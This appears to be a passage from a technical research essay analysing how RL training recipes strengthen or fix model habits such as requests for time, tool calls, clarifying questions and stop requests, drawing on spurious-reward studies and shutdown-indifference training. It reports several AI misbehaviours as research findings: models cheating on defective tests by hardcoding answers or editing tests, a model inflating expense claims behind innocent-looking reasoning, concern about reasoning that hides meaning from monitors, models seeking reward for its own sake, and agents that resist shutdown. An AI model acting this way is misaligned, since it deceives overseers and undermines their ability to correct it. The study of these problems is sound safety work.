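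Over a whole run, chance pushes partly cancel. Their typical total grows with the square root of the number of groups, while the total from a real gap grows in proportion to the number of groups, so even a small real benefit eventually outweighs chance. In this example the two totals are equal after about 57 groups, and after 1,000 groups the real gap has contributed about four times as much as chance typically does. These figures assume steps small enough to keep the asking rate near 50%. If a request has no benefit, the asking rate drifts at random.

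The reward doesn't return the asking rate to its earlier level after it drifts. If chance raises the rate from 50% to 60%, the expected update from 60% is also zero. Updates are small near 0% and 100%, so a run that drifts close to either tends to stay there for a long time.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, worked out how random rewards affect the entropy of a choice between two options. On average, the choice becomes more one-sided if the more likely option has a probability below 82.4%, and slightly less one-sided if the probability is above that. When a model's choice is still open, chance alone therefore tends to push it towards mostly asking or mostly not asking, without favouring either.

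### Rewards decided by a coin toss

Rewarding answers at random can show what a training method does to a useless habit, because no habit then earns more reward than another. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, and gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 with equal chance. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Training on correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points.

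The model wrote Python code in 65.0% of its answers before training and 95.6% after training on coin tosses, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. For this model, answers with code were right 61% of the time and answers without code at most 35%, so accuracy rose as it wrote code more often.

Code reasoning is the closest published counterpart to a request that doesn't affect the score. The model already tended to reason in code, and this became nearly universal even though the rewards didn't depend on it.

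Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, improved little or got worse under random rewards. Several never wrote code, and one OLMo model wrote code 98% of the time but did worse with it than without it.

Shao and colleagues also varied the probability of giving a reward. Probabilities of 70%, 50%, 30% and even 0.1% all eventually raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points, after a period of fluctuation. A probability of zero necessarily changed nothing, because every response in a group then received the same reward.

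When a coin toss decides each reward, a model that writes code more often has its code rewarded more often, but also denied the reward more often. Subtracting the group's mean reward makes these two effects cancel on average. In its slides, *Spurious Rewards* (2025) rejects the intuitive but inaccurate idea that coin tosses favor code simply because the model writes it more often.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four training methods by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems with random rewards. Under RLOO and REBEL, accuracy stayed flat with random rewards and rose only with correct ones. REBEL fits the model to differences in reward by regression and approximates the natural gradient. Under PPO and GRPO, random rewards changed accuracy considerably in either direction. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another.

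The researchers then replaced the language model with a two-armed bandit in which both arms paid equally well on average. Plain REINFORCE favoured neither arm, but GRPO favoured whichever arm was more likely to be chosen at the start.

The opposite outcomes from different seeds look like chance, but the consistent preference for the likelier arm is a bias. Oertell and colleagues suspect that this bias comes from the shortcuts that PPO and GRPO add to the policy gradient, such as clipping and normalisation. Clipping is the most likely cause, because dividing by the group's standard deviation can't produce the bias alone. Random advantages still average zero after the division.

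### How clipping can favour the commoner choice

PPO and GRPO often take several update steps on one batch of rollouts to save computing time. Shao and colleagues collected 1,024 rollouts at a time and split them into eight updates. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that generated the rollouts, so the code divides each token's current probability by its probability when it was sampled and tracks this ratio.

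Clipping limits how far this ratio can move, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2. It removes any push that would raise the token's probability further once the ratio is above 1.2, or lower it further once the ratio is below 0.8. It keeps pushes that would move the ratio back towards this range.

With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel on average while the ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2. Clipping removes the upward pushes when the ratio is above 1.2 and the downward pushes when it is below 0.8, so the ratio tends to move back toward that range.

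This pull is lopsided because the limits are proportional to the starting probability. In an example from Shao and colleagues, a token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never limits its increase. A token with a probability of 0.02 has an upper limit of 0.024, which a small increase can exceed.

The same arithmetic applies to a request. If the model asks 90% of the time, the upper limit for asking is 1.08, which is again out of reach, so the limits that matter are 8% and 12% for carrying on without asking. Carrying on reaches 12% when the logit for asking falls by 0.20, but reaches 8% only when that logit rises by 0.25. Clipping therefore takes effect slightly sooner when the asking rate falls than when it rises, and the rate can drift upwards even if asking doesn't improve the score. At an asking rate of 50%, the limits are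 equally far away in both directions and the bias disappears. This calculation from the clipping rule agrees with the bandit result.

If the code makes only one update per batch, every ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect, so the number of updates per batch is worth checking along with the baseline.

### The dispute over clipping

To test their explanation, Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways. They deleted clipping from the code, and they changed the batch sizes in two ways so that each batch received a single update. With clipping, random rewards made the model write more code and solve more problems, but neither change occurred reliably without it. The average probability of the sampled tokens also rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it.

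However, results from runs without clipping varied widely between seeds, and some runs still reached high accuracy. The first version of the paper, from June 2025, did not identify the exact mechanism. In the abstract revised in February 2026, Shao and colleagues give clipping bias as the explanation.

Chen and colleagues disagree. They repeated the experiment with the same model and settings, and found that clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Turning clipping off often improved accuracy, and leaving it on could lower accuracy. They also trained a Llama model without clipping, and random rewards raised its accuracy from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded at around step 150.

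The size comparison is less decisive than it looks, because under random rewards the larger part of the update averages zero and its total grows only with the square root of the number of updates. A bias 17 times smaller that always pointed the same way would match it after about 300 updates. The runs without clipping are better evidence, because they show that a model can still gain from random rewards. Shao and colleagues also saw this in some of their own runs without clipping.

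Chen and colleagues think a model's strength explains whether it gains from random rewards. They calculate how much of the signal from correct rewards is lost when a coin toss sets the rewards instead, and find that the loss is smaller for models that already answer most questions correctly. In a group of sixteen answers with twelve correct, correct rewards would give those twelve a combined advantage of 3, before any division by the standard deviation. Random rewards reduce this by 3 on average, which leaves zero. A strong model loses less signal because it has less to lose, which doesn't explain why it would improve.

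Another possible explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, cites a finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The review treats the question as open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. Memorisation could explain a rise in accuracy, but not obviously why the model wrote more code.

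For requests, clipping's effect on entropy matters more than its effect on accuracy, and the sources mostly agree about entropy. Chen and colleagues saw entropy fall steadily with clipping and rise without it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same fall under random rewards in three model families and with several reward distributions. It finds that the upper clipping limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. *Learning on the Job* (2025) found that entropy also fell steadily with real rewards when the upper limit was 1.2. Raising the limit to 1.28 reversed the fall and greatly improved test accuracy.

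As a model's entropy falls, it makes its usual choices more consistently. If it usually asks for more time, it will probably end up asking in nearly every case. A developer can't tell from entropy alone which choice is becoming more common, so they would still have to count the requests.

The direction can also depend on the prompts. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained OLMo 3 with random rewards on either 100 mathematics prompts or 10,000 mixed ones. On the mixed prompts, entropy jumped around step 400 and every benchmark score collapsed. On the narrow mathematics set, entropy fell slightly. The model's score on school mathematics dropped from 86% to about 32%, while its scores on general knowledge and instruction following fell by only two or three points. A Qwen model improved when trained on the narrow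 set, as in the original experiment, but hardly improved when trained on a broad one.

Clay and colleagues attribute the narrow result to random rewards reaching common answers more often, an argument that Shao's team had rejected. Their measurements don't depend on this explanation. However, the narrow set also repeated each prompt far more often, so breadth may not be the only cause. If the pattern also holds for requests, a useless request is more likely to become fixed in a run on a few similar tasks than in one that covers many.

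Developers rarely train on random rewards deliberately, but a faulty grader can have a similar effect. Lambert, who worked on the original experiment, warns in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that buggy scoring will push a model towards whatever bias the training code has.

### When the commoner of two equal strategies gains

Even an unbiased update can favour one of two equally good ways of working. The research group Geodesic illustrated this in 2026 with a toy model that chooses among three actions. Two of them earn the same high reward and the third earns less. A single softmax, the function that turns a list of logits into probabilities, covers all three. On average, the logit of action k changes at the rate

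$$\dot\eta_k=p_k\,(r_k-\bar r)$$

where p is the action's probability, r its reward and r̄ the model's current average reward. As in the analysis by Sinha and colleagues, the commoner of the two good actions grows faster, and eventually it takes over.

When the two good actions start out equally likely, chance determines which one training comes to favor. Geodesic simulated RLOO training from such a start, and different runs drifted towards different good actions. Whichever action the model sampled more at first became more likely, so the model sampled it more in the next round. Larger groups and smaller steps reduced the spread between runs.

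In a second toy model, one action earned a reward of 0.8 and another earned 1. When the better action was rare at first, the model learned the worse one and switched only after much more training. Training could likewise favor a familiar way of working over a useful request, at least for a while, even if the familiar way scores slightly lower.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version. The proof assumes that the model is a mixture of fixed strategies, that training changes only the weights of the mixture, and that a single softmax sets those weights. It also assumes that the strategies don't all earn the same reward and that the training steps are vanishingly small. Under these conditions, the weight of every strategy that earns less than the best one tends to zero. If two strategies tie for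 best, the more common one keeps growing relative to the rarer one.

The second part follows from the formula that Sinha and colleagues give for the ratio of two outcomes. If strategies i and j both earn the highest reward r*, their advantages are equal, and the formula becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=(r^*-\bar r)\,(p_i-p_j).$$

The first factor is positive as long as a worse strategy still has any probability, because the average is then below the best. The second factor is positive if i is more common than j. The ratio therefore rises, which keeps i more common than j, so the ratio keeps rising.

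Barzdukas and colleagues also trained a language model to answer as one of two characters, Alice or Bob, and reinforcement learning made the higher-scoring character take over. This finding fits the first part of the result, but the experiment didn't test what happens in a tie.

### Applying the result to a request

In the three-action model, a strategy that includes a request could become more common simply because the worst strategy doesn't include one. Asking would then correlate with higher scores overall, and the ordinary reward gap would explain why asking spreads. A fairer test makes asking independent of success.

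Suppose the model asks with probability 0.75 and succeeds with probability 0.4, whether or not it asks. The average reward is 0.4, so a success has an advantage of +0.6 and a failure −0.4. If one softmax covers all four outcomes (asking or not, and succeeding or failing), each logit changes at a rate equal to the outcome's probability times its advantage.

| Outcome | Probability | Advantage | Rate of change of logit | Rate of change of probability |
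|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks, succeeds | 0.30 | +0.6 | +0.18 | +0.0630 |
| Asks, fails | 0.45 | −0.4 | −0.18 | −0.0675 |
| Doesn't ask, succeeds | 0.10 | +0.6 | +0.06 | +0.0090 |
| Doesn't ask, fails | 0.15 | −0.4 | −0.06 | −0.0045 |

The last column takes one more step. A softmax responds only to differences between logits, so we first find the average rate of change of the logits, weighted by probability:

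$$0.30(0.18)+0.45(-0.18)+0.10(0.06)+0.15(-0.06)=-0.03.$$

Each probability then changes at a rate equal to itself times the amount by which its logit's rate exceeds that average. For the first row this is 0.30 × (0.18 + 0.03) = 0.063. Adding the two rows in which the model asks gives

$$0.0630-0.0675=-0.0045.$$

The asking rate initially falls by 0.0045 per unit of time, where time is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. It falls because asking and failing is the most common outcome and the softmax therefore lowers that outcome's logit quickly, not because of anything about asking itself.

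If the success rate is 0.6 instead, the most common outcome is asking and succeeding, and the same steps give +0.0045. In general, for an asking rate of p and a success rate of s, the initial rate of change is

$$p(1-p)(2p-1)\;s(1-s)(2s-1).$$

The more common choice therefore becomes more likely if the model succeeds more than half the time, and less likely if it fails more than half the time. There is no effect if either the success rate or the asking rate is exactly 50%.

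The initial dip in the asking rate is consistent with the amplification result, which favours the more common of two equally good outcomes regardless of the success rate. From the start, successes with a request become more common relative to successes without one. The asking rate dips only because failures with a request shrink faster than successes with a request grow. Under the same equations, the asking rate bottoms out at just under 74.9% and is back at 75% by the time about half of the attempts succeed. When 90% of them succeed, the model asks 89% of the time.

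During training, unequal practice creates a reward gap, as it did for the model that asked 90% of the time. The success rate initially rises by 0.086 per unit of time after asking and by 0.029 otherwise.

Suppose we instead describe the same model with one logit that controls whether it asks and a separate one that controls whether the attempt succeeds. The average advantage is then 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0 both after asking and after not asking, so the expected push on the asking logit is zero. Training raises the success rate equally in both cases, so the asking rate stays at 75%.

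The natural gradient also does not change the asking rate, even with one softmax. It removes the extra factor of probability from each logit's rate, so a common outcome's logit no longer moves faster because the model samples that outcome more often. Each outcome's probability then changes at a rate equal to that probability times the outcome's advantage. For the two outcomes with a request, these rates sum to 0.30 × 0.6 − 0.45 × 0.4 = 0. The ratio of asking to not asking also stays at three to one among both successes and failures, so the asking rate never changes.

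Separate logits seem closer to how a language model works. One token determines whether it makes the request, and thousands of others, each with its own probabilities, determine whether the episode succeeds. A single softmax makes more sense if the model adopts a style of working at the start, such as that of a careful engineer who checks in with people, and the request is part of that style. Real models share weights between all these decisions, so they probably fall between the two cases.

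With separate logits, it would take a true reward gap of about 0.13 to move the asking rate as fast as the single softmax does at the start. Geodesic says its toy models don't prove that the same effects occur in language models. It proposes giving a model a harmless trait before reinforcement learning, varying how often the trait appears, and measuring how much of it survives.

### Requests that outlive their usefulness

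A request can also become common for a good reason that later disappears. Early in training, an extra hour may turn many failures into passes, so the model learns to request it. Later the model becomes fast enough to finish in thirty minutes. Requesting the hour then no longer raises the reward, so the expected update no longer changes how often the model requests it. If the model was asking 80% of the time by then, it will continue at about that rate unless chance or something else in the recipe changes it.

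The best evidence that habits can outlast their usefulness comes from written reasoning. In one experiment, a model learned to approve or deny loan applications under a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians and denying Americans, and wrote out its reasoning before each decision. After training, a researcher made it decide without writing any reasoning. Its accuracy fell only slightly, so it could mostly apply the rule without the written reasoning.

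The proposed explanation is that such reasoning is vestigial. At first, some kinds of reasoning accompany correct decisions, and training reinforces them. Once the model can reach the decision without writing anything, episodes with and without the reasoning score the same, so training doesn't favor dropping it.

Other versions of the loan experiment show that the reasoning training reinforces depends heavily on what accompanies success early on. When the hidden rule was to approve applicants with a negative income, a model that mentioned income usually drew the sensible conclusion, which was wrong under this rule. Training therefore favoured reasoning that left income out, even though the rule was based entirely on income. A request could disappear for a similar reason if the model at first makes poor use of what it is granted.

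The test without reasoning used only the fully trained model, so it shows that the model no longer needed the text, but not whether the text had ever been useful. Running the same test on earlier versions of the model would show whether the habit of writing the text once helped or only happened to accompany success.

One commenter on the experiment guessed that ordinary training on outcomes removes most useless reasoning. The commenter thought the known examples came from unfamiliar inputs or from training that penalised the reasoning itself, and that some models ramble only because nothing in their training discouraged length. The researcher who proposed the explanation questioned whether the inputs had been unfamiliar, but agreed that a penalty on length would probably remove useless reasoning. The researcher still advised against such a penalty because it might teach models to pack hidden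 meaning into fewer words. Another participant had noted that longer reasoning also leaves more room for hidden messages.

Another commenter described a model that filed expense claims. Training rewarded it for getting more money and penalised it for openly planning to lie. It then inflated its claims while writing innocent reasoning, and it still inflated them when the commenter deleted the reasoning.

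The objection about length also applies to requests, because many of them use extra computing time or can delay the work while the model waits for a reply. If the score falls as a result, a request that has stopped helping will have a negative reward gap and should eventually become less frequent. A small reduction in reward acts slowly, though. If the model asks 80% of the time, half of its rollouts pass and each request lowers the reward by 0.02, it takes more than 500 groups of eight rollouts before the steady downward push outweighs the typical effect of chance.

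## Choosing how to grant a request and how to score the episode

A developer who grants a request still controls the reward gap by choosing how the grant affects the rest of the episode and how to score the episode.

A grant can't affect the score if the developer carries it out after the tests have run. Suppose the coding model asks for a donation to charity, or for a message to be sent to the library's maintainer. Granting either request at that point adds nothing to the reward gap, whatever the size of the donation. When Claude Opus 4.6 chose a charity donation in Mallen's trial, the offer was $50 plus $5 for completing the task, and Redwood Research reports that Mallen paid the full $55. Even the $5 that depended on success wouldn't count as reward in a training run, because the optimiser uses only the test score.

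The request itself can still affect the score. Writing it takes tokens, a promised donation may change how hard the model works afterwards, and a grader that reads the transcript may raise or lower the score because of the request. To keep the gap close to zero, a developer can acknowledge the request with a fixed reply, grant it after scoring and hide it from the grader.

### Tools, hints and extra time

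Grants that help with the task do create a reward gap. The best evidence comes from tool calls, which are requests that software grants automatically. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, proved that in an idealised version of training, the share of rollouts that call a tool changes at the rate

$$\dot I=I(1-I)(C-D)$$

where I is that share, C is the accuracy of rollouts with a tool call and D is the accuracy of rollouts without one. C − D is the reward gap, so this is the earlier result again. It describes the probability instead of the logit because the idealised training follows the natural gradient.

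They also ran an experiment with a Qwen model that reads images and can zoom in or run Python code. They first fine-tuned three versions of it, each on a different set of examples. The sets differed in how many tool calls each tool-using example contained. They then ran the same GRPO training on all three versions, rewarding only correct final answers.

| Calls per tool-using example | Effect of tool access on accuracy before GRPO | Rollouts with a tool call before GRPO | After GRPO |
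|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 points | 67.7% | 75.0% |
| 2 or 3 | −14.7 points | 58.5% | 20.8% |
| 4 or more | −20.1 points | 50.6% | 5.4% |

The same tools were available in all three runs, but the model nearly stopped using them where they had made its answers much worse. The first row fits the formula less well, since tool use rose although the tools made almost no difference. The accuracy comparison includes questions on which the model calls no tools, so it only roughly indicates the gap within each group. A single run can also drift by chance.

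The many-call examples averaged only 161 tokens of reasoning before each call, compared with 623 in the single-call set. When Hu and colleagues kept only the many-call examples with the most reasoning per call, tool access raised accuracy by 1.2 points after GRPO instead of lowering it by 2.7. The value of an extra hour likewise depends on what the model can do with it, so the same grant can have a positive gap for one model and a negative gap for another.

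When a tool does help, models tend to use it more as training continues. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) trained a model with RLOO on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. As accuracy improved, the average number of working tool calls per rollout rose from below one to about one.

Tool use can grow beyond what is useful. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) found in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* that training on correctness alone eventually increased tool-call turns by 65%. They also tested existing models on school mathematics with and without tools. Tools lowered average accuracy by 3 to 14 points, depending on the type of model, on questions that a model usually solved unaided, and raised it on harder ones. Part of that contrast is probably an artefact, because they used the same unaided attempts to sort the questions and to measure accuracy without tools. But the models called tools almost as often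 on the easy questions as on the hard ones. Perhaps training on hard prompts reinforces the calls, and the habit carries over through shared weights to easy prompts, where every attempt in most groups passes and training therefore does little to discourage the calls. When Zeng and colleagues rewarded efficiency as well as correctness, tool-call turns fell by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter one, with no loss of accuracy.

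### Useful tools that training abandons

A model may also stop using a tool that it could have learned to use well. *Pixel Reasoner* (2025) calls this a learning trap. Its model reasoned well in text but was new to visual operations such as zooming, and ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to bypass them. To counter this, the paper added a bonus for attempting a visual operation on questions where the model rarely tried one, and capped the number of operations.

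*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar problem and solution. When only accuracy was rewarded, the model stayed near one tool call per sample. When every call was rewarded regardless of its use, the model called tools very often, and many of the calls were redundant. A two-stage curriculum that first rewarded tool use and then dropped that reward worked better, and the model continued to make three to five calls per sample. A model can therefore keep making a request after the developer removes a temporary bonus for it.

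In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on nine million puzzle games to find out how often a rare action must succeed before training picks it up. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a chest 80% of the time, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is the better bet. When this switch appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions in the original games, 9 of 10 reinforcement learning runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in at most 1 of 232, none of 90 runs did. Training even cut the model's small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half. The expected update at that decision should have slightly raised this probability, so the fall probably came from updates on the many other decisions where the key was right,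 which changed the same weights.

The best predictor of whether a run would learn the switch was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would use the new tool and win. A run had a 50% chance of learning it with about 35 such groups, a 10% chance with 10, and a 90% chance with 80. If a model makes a useful request in one rollout per thousand and then succeeds half the time, about 0.4% of groups of eight will contain a successful request, so it takes nearly 8,800 groups to expect 35 of them. If the model makes the request 2% of the time, about 450 groups are enough. The threshold varies with the recipe, but when a helpful request is rare, a developer who wants it to spread may need to demonstrate it in fine-tuning first.

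### Clarifying questions

Questions to the user resemble ordinary requests more than tool calls do, and researchers usually penalize them. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) trained a shopping assistant to work out which item a customer meant. A correct answer scored +1, a wrong one scored −1, and each question subtracted 0.1. If two items fit the description, guessing scores 0 on average, while asking one question and then answering correctly scores 0.9. If only one item fits, a question needlessly lowers the score by 0.1.

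Before training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model asked a question in 52% of the conversations that needed none, and asked nothing in 74% of the conversations that needed at least one. Fine-tuning on ideal examples corrected both faults. GRPO mostly preserved this improvement, but in one of five runs the model stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 training episodes. By the end of that run, it answered after a single question in 84% of the conversations that needed two or three. The second question was still worth asking, so the reward gap doesn't explain why the model stopped. Fewer than one in ten training conversations needed more than one question, which gave the model little training in asking a second.

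Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, even this small penalty can produce a large negative advantage. If four rollouts all answer correctly but one asks an unnecessary question, that rollout gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had scored 0.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, directly scored the decision to ask. On an ambiguous prompt, a rollout gained 0.30 for asking and lost 0.30 for not asking. On a clear prompt, it lost 0.30 for asking and gained nothing for answering straight away. This rule alone adds 0.6 to the reward gap between asking and not asking on ambiguous prompts and subtracts 0.3 from it on clear ones. A second reward term favoured questions whose replies made the correct answer more predictable.

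After fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model never asked anything when tested on questions about financial tables. After reinforcement learning, it asked on 87% of the ambiguous prompts and 26% of the clear ones. Without the signed bonus, it asked on far fewer ambiguous prompts. Some training rollouts must have contained questions early on, since a group without any has no gap between rollouts that ask and rollouts that don't. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) also adds a bonus and accumulated penalties for the agent's questions to the task-completion reward.

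A small mistake in such a scheme can reinforce asking for its own sake. In Agarwal and Agarwal's *ClarifyRL* (2026), a hackathon project, the model could ask up to six questions before submitting a plan. An episode that ran out of steps kept a reward of 0.02 to 0.05 for earlier progress, while a submitted plan might score 0, so the model learned to keep asking and never submit. The developers fixed this with a penalty of 0.1 for submitting nothing and a bonus of 0.05 for submitting a plan. Their best model then averaged 5.48 questions per episode, up from 5.20 before training. This small increase is weak evidence because the untrained model was already close to the six-question limit.

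### Requests to stop or skip a task

Unlike most grants, permission to stop ends the episode, so the developer has to decide how to score an unfinished task. Suppose the model passes a hard prompt 20% of the time and an easy one 80% of the time, its average reward across all tasks is 0.5, and it asks to stop at the start of a quarter of its rollouts. The expected push on asking then depends on the score as follows.

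| Score for stopping | Gap on the hard prompt | Push | Gap on the easy prompt | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | −0.038 | −0.8 | −0.15 |
| 0.5, the average across all tasks | +0.3 | +0.056 | −0.3 | −0.056 |
| Mean of the rollouts that attempted the same prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Scoring a stopped episode 0 discourages stopping whenever success is possible, because failure also scores 0. If success is impossible, stopping and trying both score 0, so a model gains nothing by correctly reporting that the task is hopeless. If success scored +1 and failure −1 instead, stopping would score higher on average than trying whenever the chance of success was below half.

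Scoring a stop with the average reward across all tasks teaches the model to skip hard prompts and attempt easy ones, so it gets less practice where it most needs it. Redwood Research mentions the average reward from the last 10,000 training steps as a possible neutral outcome in its experiments on preferences, but such an average isn't neutral as a training score for stopping.

Scoring a stopped rollout at the mean of the attempts at the same prompt neither reinforces nor discourages the request, in every group and not just on average. Suppose two of eight rollouts stop and two of the other six pass. Each stopped rollout scores 1/3, which leaves the group's mean at 1/3, so its advantage is zero. The two passes have advantages of +2/3 and the four failures −1/3. These sum to zero, so their effects on the shared decision to try also cancel. Chance therefore can't change the request rate through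 this comparison. However, the group supplies only six attempts to learn from instead of eight, and if all eight rollouts stop, there is no mean to use and the developer has to drop the group.

This neutrality holds only if the model chooses at the start. In the earlier example, a third of rollouts get stuck at minute twenty-five, and a stuck rollout that carries on passes 20% of the time. If 70% of the stuck rollouts ask to stop, the rollouts that finish the task average 0.72, mainly because most of them never got stuck. If a stopped rollout gets that score, stopping scores 0.52 higher on average than carrying on, and the expected push on the request is +0.11. A fair score for stopping midway has to come from rollouts that reached the same point, for example by branching new rollouts from there.

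### Leaving the request out of the loss

Another option is to leave the request's tokens out of the loss, the quantity the optimiser minimises. Rewards then don't directly make the request's wording more or less likely. *Pixel Reasoner* left erroneous visual operations out of the loss while preparing its model for reinforcement learning, so that the model wouldn't learn to repeat them.

They still push on the decision, because rollouts that don't ask also train it. With the mean reward as the baseline, rollouts that ask have an average advantage of (1 − p)Δ and the others have −pΔ. The expected push therefore has two parts:

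$$\underbrace{p(1-p)^2\Delta}_{\text{rollouts that ask}}+\underbrace{p^2(1-p)\Delta}_{\text{rollouts that don't}}=p(1-p)\Delta.$$

Masking the request removes only the first part and leaves a fraction p of the original push. If the model asks 90% of the time, 90% of the push remains.

Masking requests can even create a push where there was none. On the easy prompt from the comparison of recipes, every rollout passes, the batch mean is 0.5, and the model asks 90% of the time. Normally, the pushes from rollouts that ask and rollouts that don't cancel on average. Masking the requests leaves only the downward pushes from rollouts that don't ask, an average of −0.045 across all rollouts, so training steadily discourages a harmless request.

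To avoid both problems, the developer has to mask the choice of whether to make a request, both in rollouts with a request and in rollouts without one. This is practical if the model fills in a yes-or-no field at a fixed point, but much harder if a request can appear anywhere in free text. Even with the choice masked, the reasoning before the request and the work after the grant remain in the loss, and training on them can still change the decision through shared weights.

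### Training a model to have no preference

Neutral scoring stops training from strengthening a preference but doesn't remove one that the model already has. DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, trains indifference directly. Its purpose is to make agents neutral about when somebody shuts them down, in the hope that they won't resist. The agent faces the same task many times without remembering its earlier choices, and its reward on attempt i is

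$$r=\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}.$$

Here k is the number of options, a is how many times the agent has already picked its current option, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. The fraction c/m is the value the agent collects divided by the most it could have collected under that option, so an option doesn't give a higher reward just because it offers more value.

The first factor lowers the reward for an option that the agent has overused. Suppose λ is 0.9 and an agent has asked for more time in eight of its first ten attempts. On the eleventh, asking multiplies its reward by 0.9³, or 0.73, while not asking multiplies it by 0.9⁻³, or 1.37. Because the agent can't remember its earlier choices, its best policy is to choose each option with equal probability and then perform as well as it can.

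Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested this on small agents that collect coins in a grid, where pressing a button delays the shutdown. They also turned the grids into multiple-choice questions and trained a language model on them with RLOO. Neutrality was the entropy of the choice between a short and a long run, with a maximum of 1 when the two are equally likely. Usefulness was the share of the available coin value that the agent collected. On unseen tests, the language model scored 0.96 for neutrality and 1.0 for usefulness. For a single question, a neutrality of 0.96 means a split of about 62% to 38%. The small agents scored about 0.75 on both measures, and their usefulness scores were 11% to 18% higher than those of agents trained with an ordinary reward.

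DReST would train a model that rarely makes a request to make it more often, and a model that usually makes it to make it less often. That suits cases where the developer wants the model to be indifferent between requesting and not requesting, but it would be a poor way to train requests for hints, which are useful only at some moments. The language model result also comes from short multiple-choice questions, which are very different from an agent deciding whether to stop halfway through a repair.

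### Paying for reports of broken tasks

Some requests deserve reinforcement, and a report that the task is faulty is a good candidate. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight frontier models coding problems with defective tests. Without any intervention, the models cheated in 23.6% of episodes, for example by hardcoding answers or editing the tests. A tool for reporting defects cut this to 15.0%, a written policy against cheating cut it to 9.7%, and the two together cut it to 5.3%, with no detectable loss in problems solved. Gomez did no training, so the results show that models will use such a channel without being rewarded for it, but not how training would change the rate.

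*Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable* proposes rewarding a model during training for reporting that a task is open to cheating. If judges accept the report, the episode scores more than a pass, perhaps 110% of a passing score. Nobody has tested the scheme, but if seven rollouts cheat their way to a score of 1 and the eighth files an accepted report for 1.1, GRPO gives the report an advantage of +2.65 and each cheat −0.38. Training then makes cheating less likely, even though it passed every test.

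The model could learn to report tasks that have no flaw. Under the proposal, developers would therefore ask it to explain the flaw and submit two nearly identical wrong answers, only one of which exploits the flaw and passes. They would also include some tasks they believe to be secure and treat reports on those tasks as suspicious. If the model occasionally made a mistaken report, they would not update it, but would give it the same task again without the option to report.

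Leaving out rejected reports amounts to scoring them at the baseline, so a false report can gain from a judge's mistake but never lose. If attempts at a hard task average 0.4, an accepted report scores 1.1, and the judges wrongly accept 5% of false reports, then a false report is worth 0.05 × (1.1 − 0.4) = 0.035 more than an attempt on average. A penalty of about 0.04 on each rejected report would cancel this gain. The proposal includes penalties, but mainly for models that report too often, so small gains from occasional false reports could build up before the penalties apply.

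### When the model wants reward itself

A model might also want a high score for its own sake. OpenAI looked for this in checkpoints from an o3 reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. It fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on synthetic documents in which the grader and another authority, such as the developers, preferred opposite coding styles. Later checkpoints tended to side with the grader more than earlier ones.

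A developer can easily grant a model's request for a score by giving every rollout a reward of 1. Under GRPO or RLOO, this doesn't grant a request for reinforcement, because a group of identical rewards produces an update of zero.

This matters for Redwood Research's main example, a model that wants developers to compute an update from a reward of 1 but doesn't care whether they deploy the result. With a group baseline, that update would change nothing. To reinforce the model, the developers would have to drop the baseline or compare the rollout with worse ones. They could do this on a spare copy of the weights.

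Redwood Research would add a small bonus for good work so that the model keeps trying. If the bonus is 0.05 and half the rollouts earn it, GRPO's division by the standard deviation produces the same advantages as ordinary rewards of 1 and 0 would.

| Rewards for success and failure | Advantages with division | Advantages without division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | ±1 | ±0.5 |
| 1.05 and 1.00 | ±1 | ±0.025 |

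A model that cares about its score has little reason to cheat for an extra 0.05. But if cheating earns the bonus, GRPO reinforces it as strongly as if the rewards were 1 and 0, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The guaranteed reward may therefore satisfy the model's desire for reward without reducing the training pressure that produced it. Removing the division makes the advantages twenty times smaller, but if every task used the small bonus, an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales updates by their recent size, would undo much of this. Redwood Research's scheme avoids the problem by keeping these updates away from the deployed model.

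### Spillway motivations

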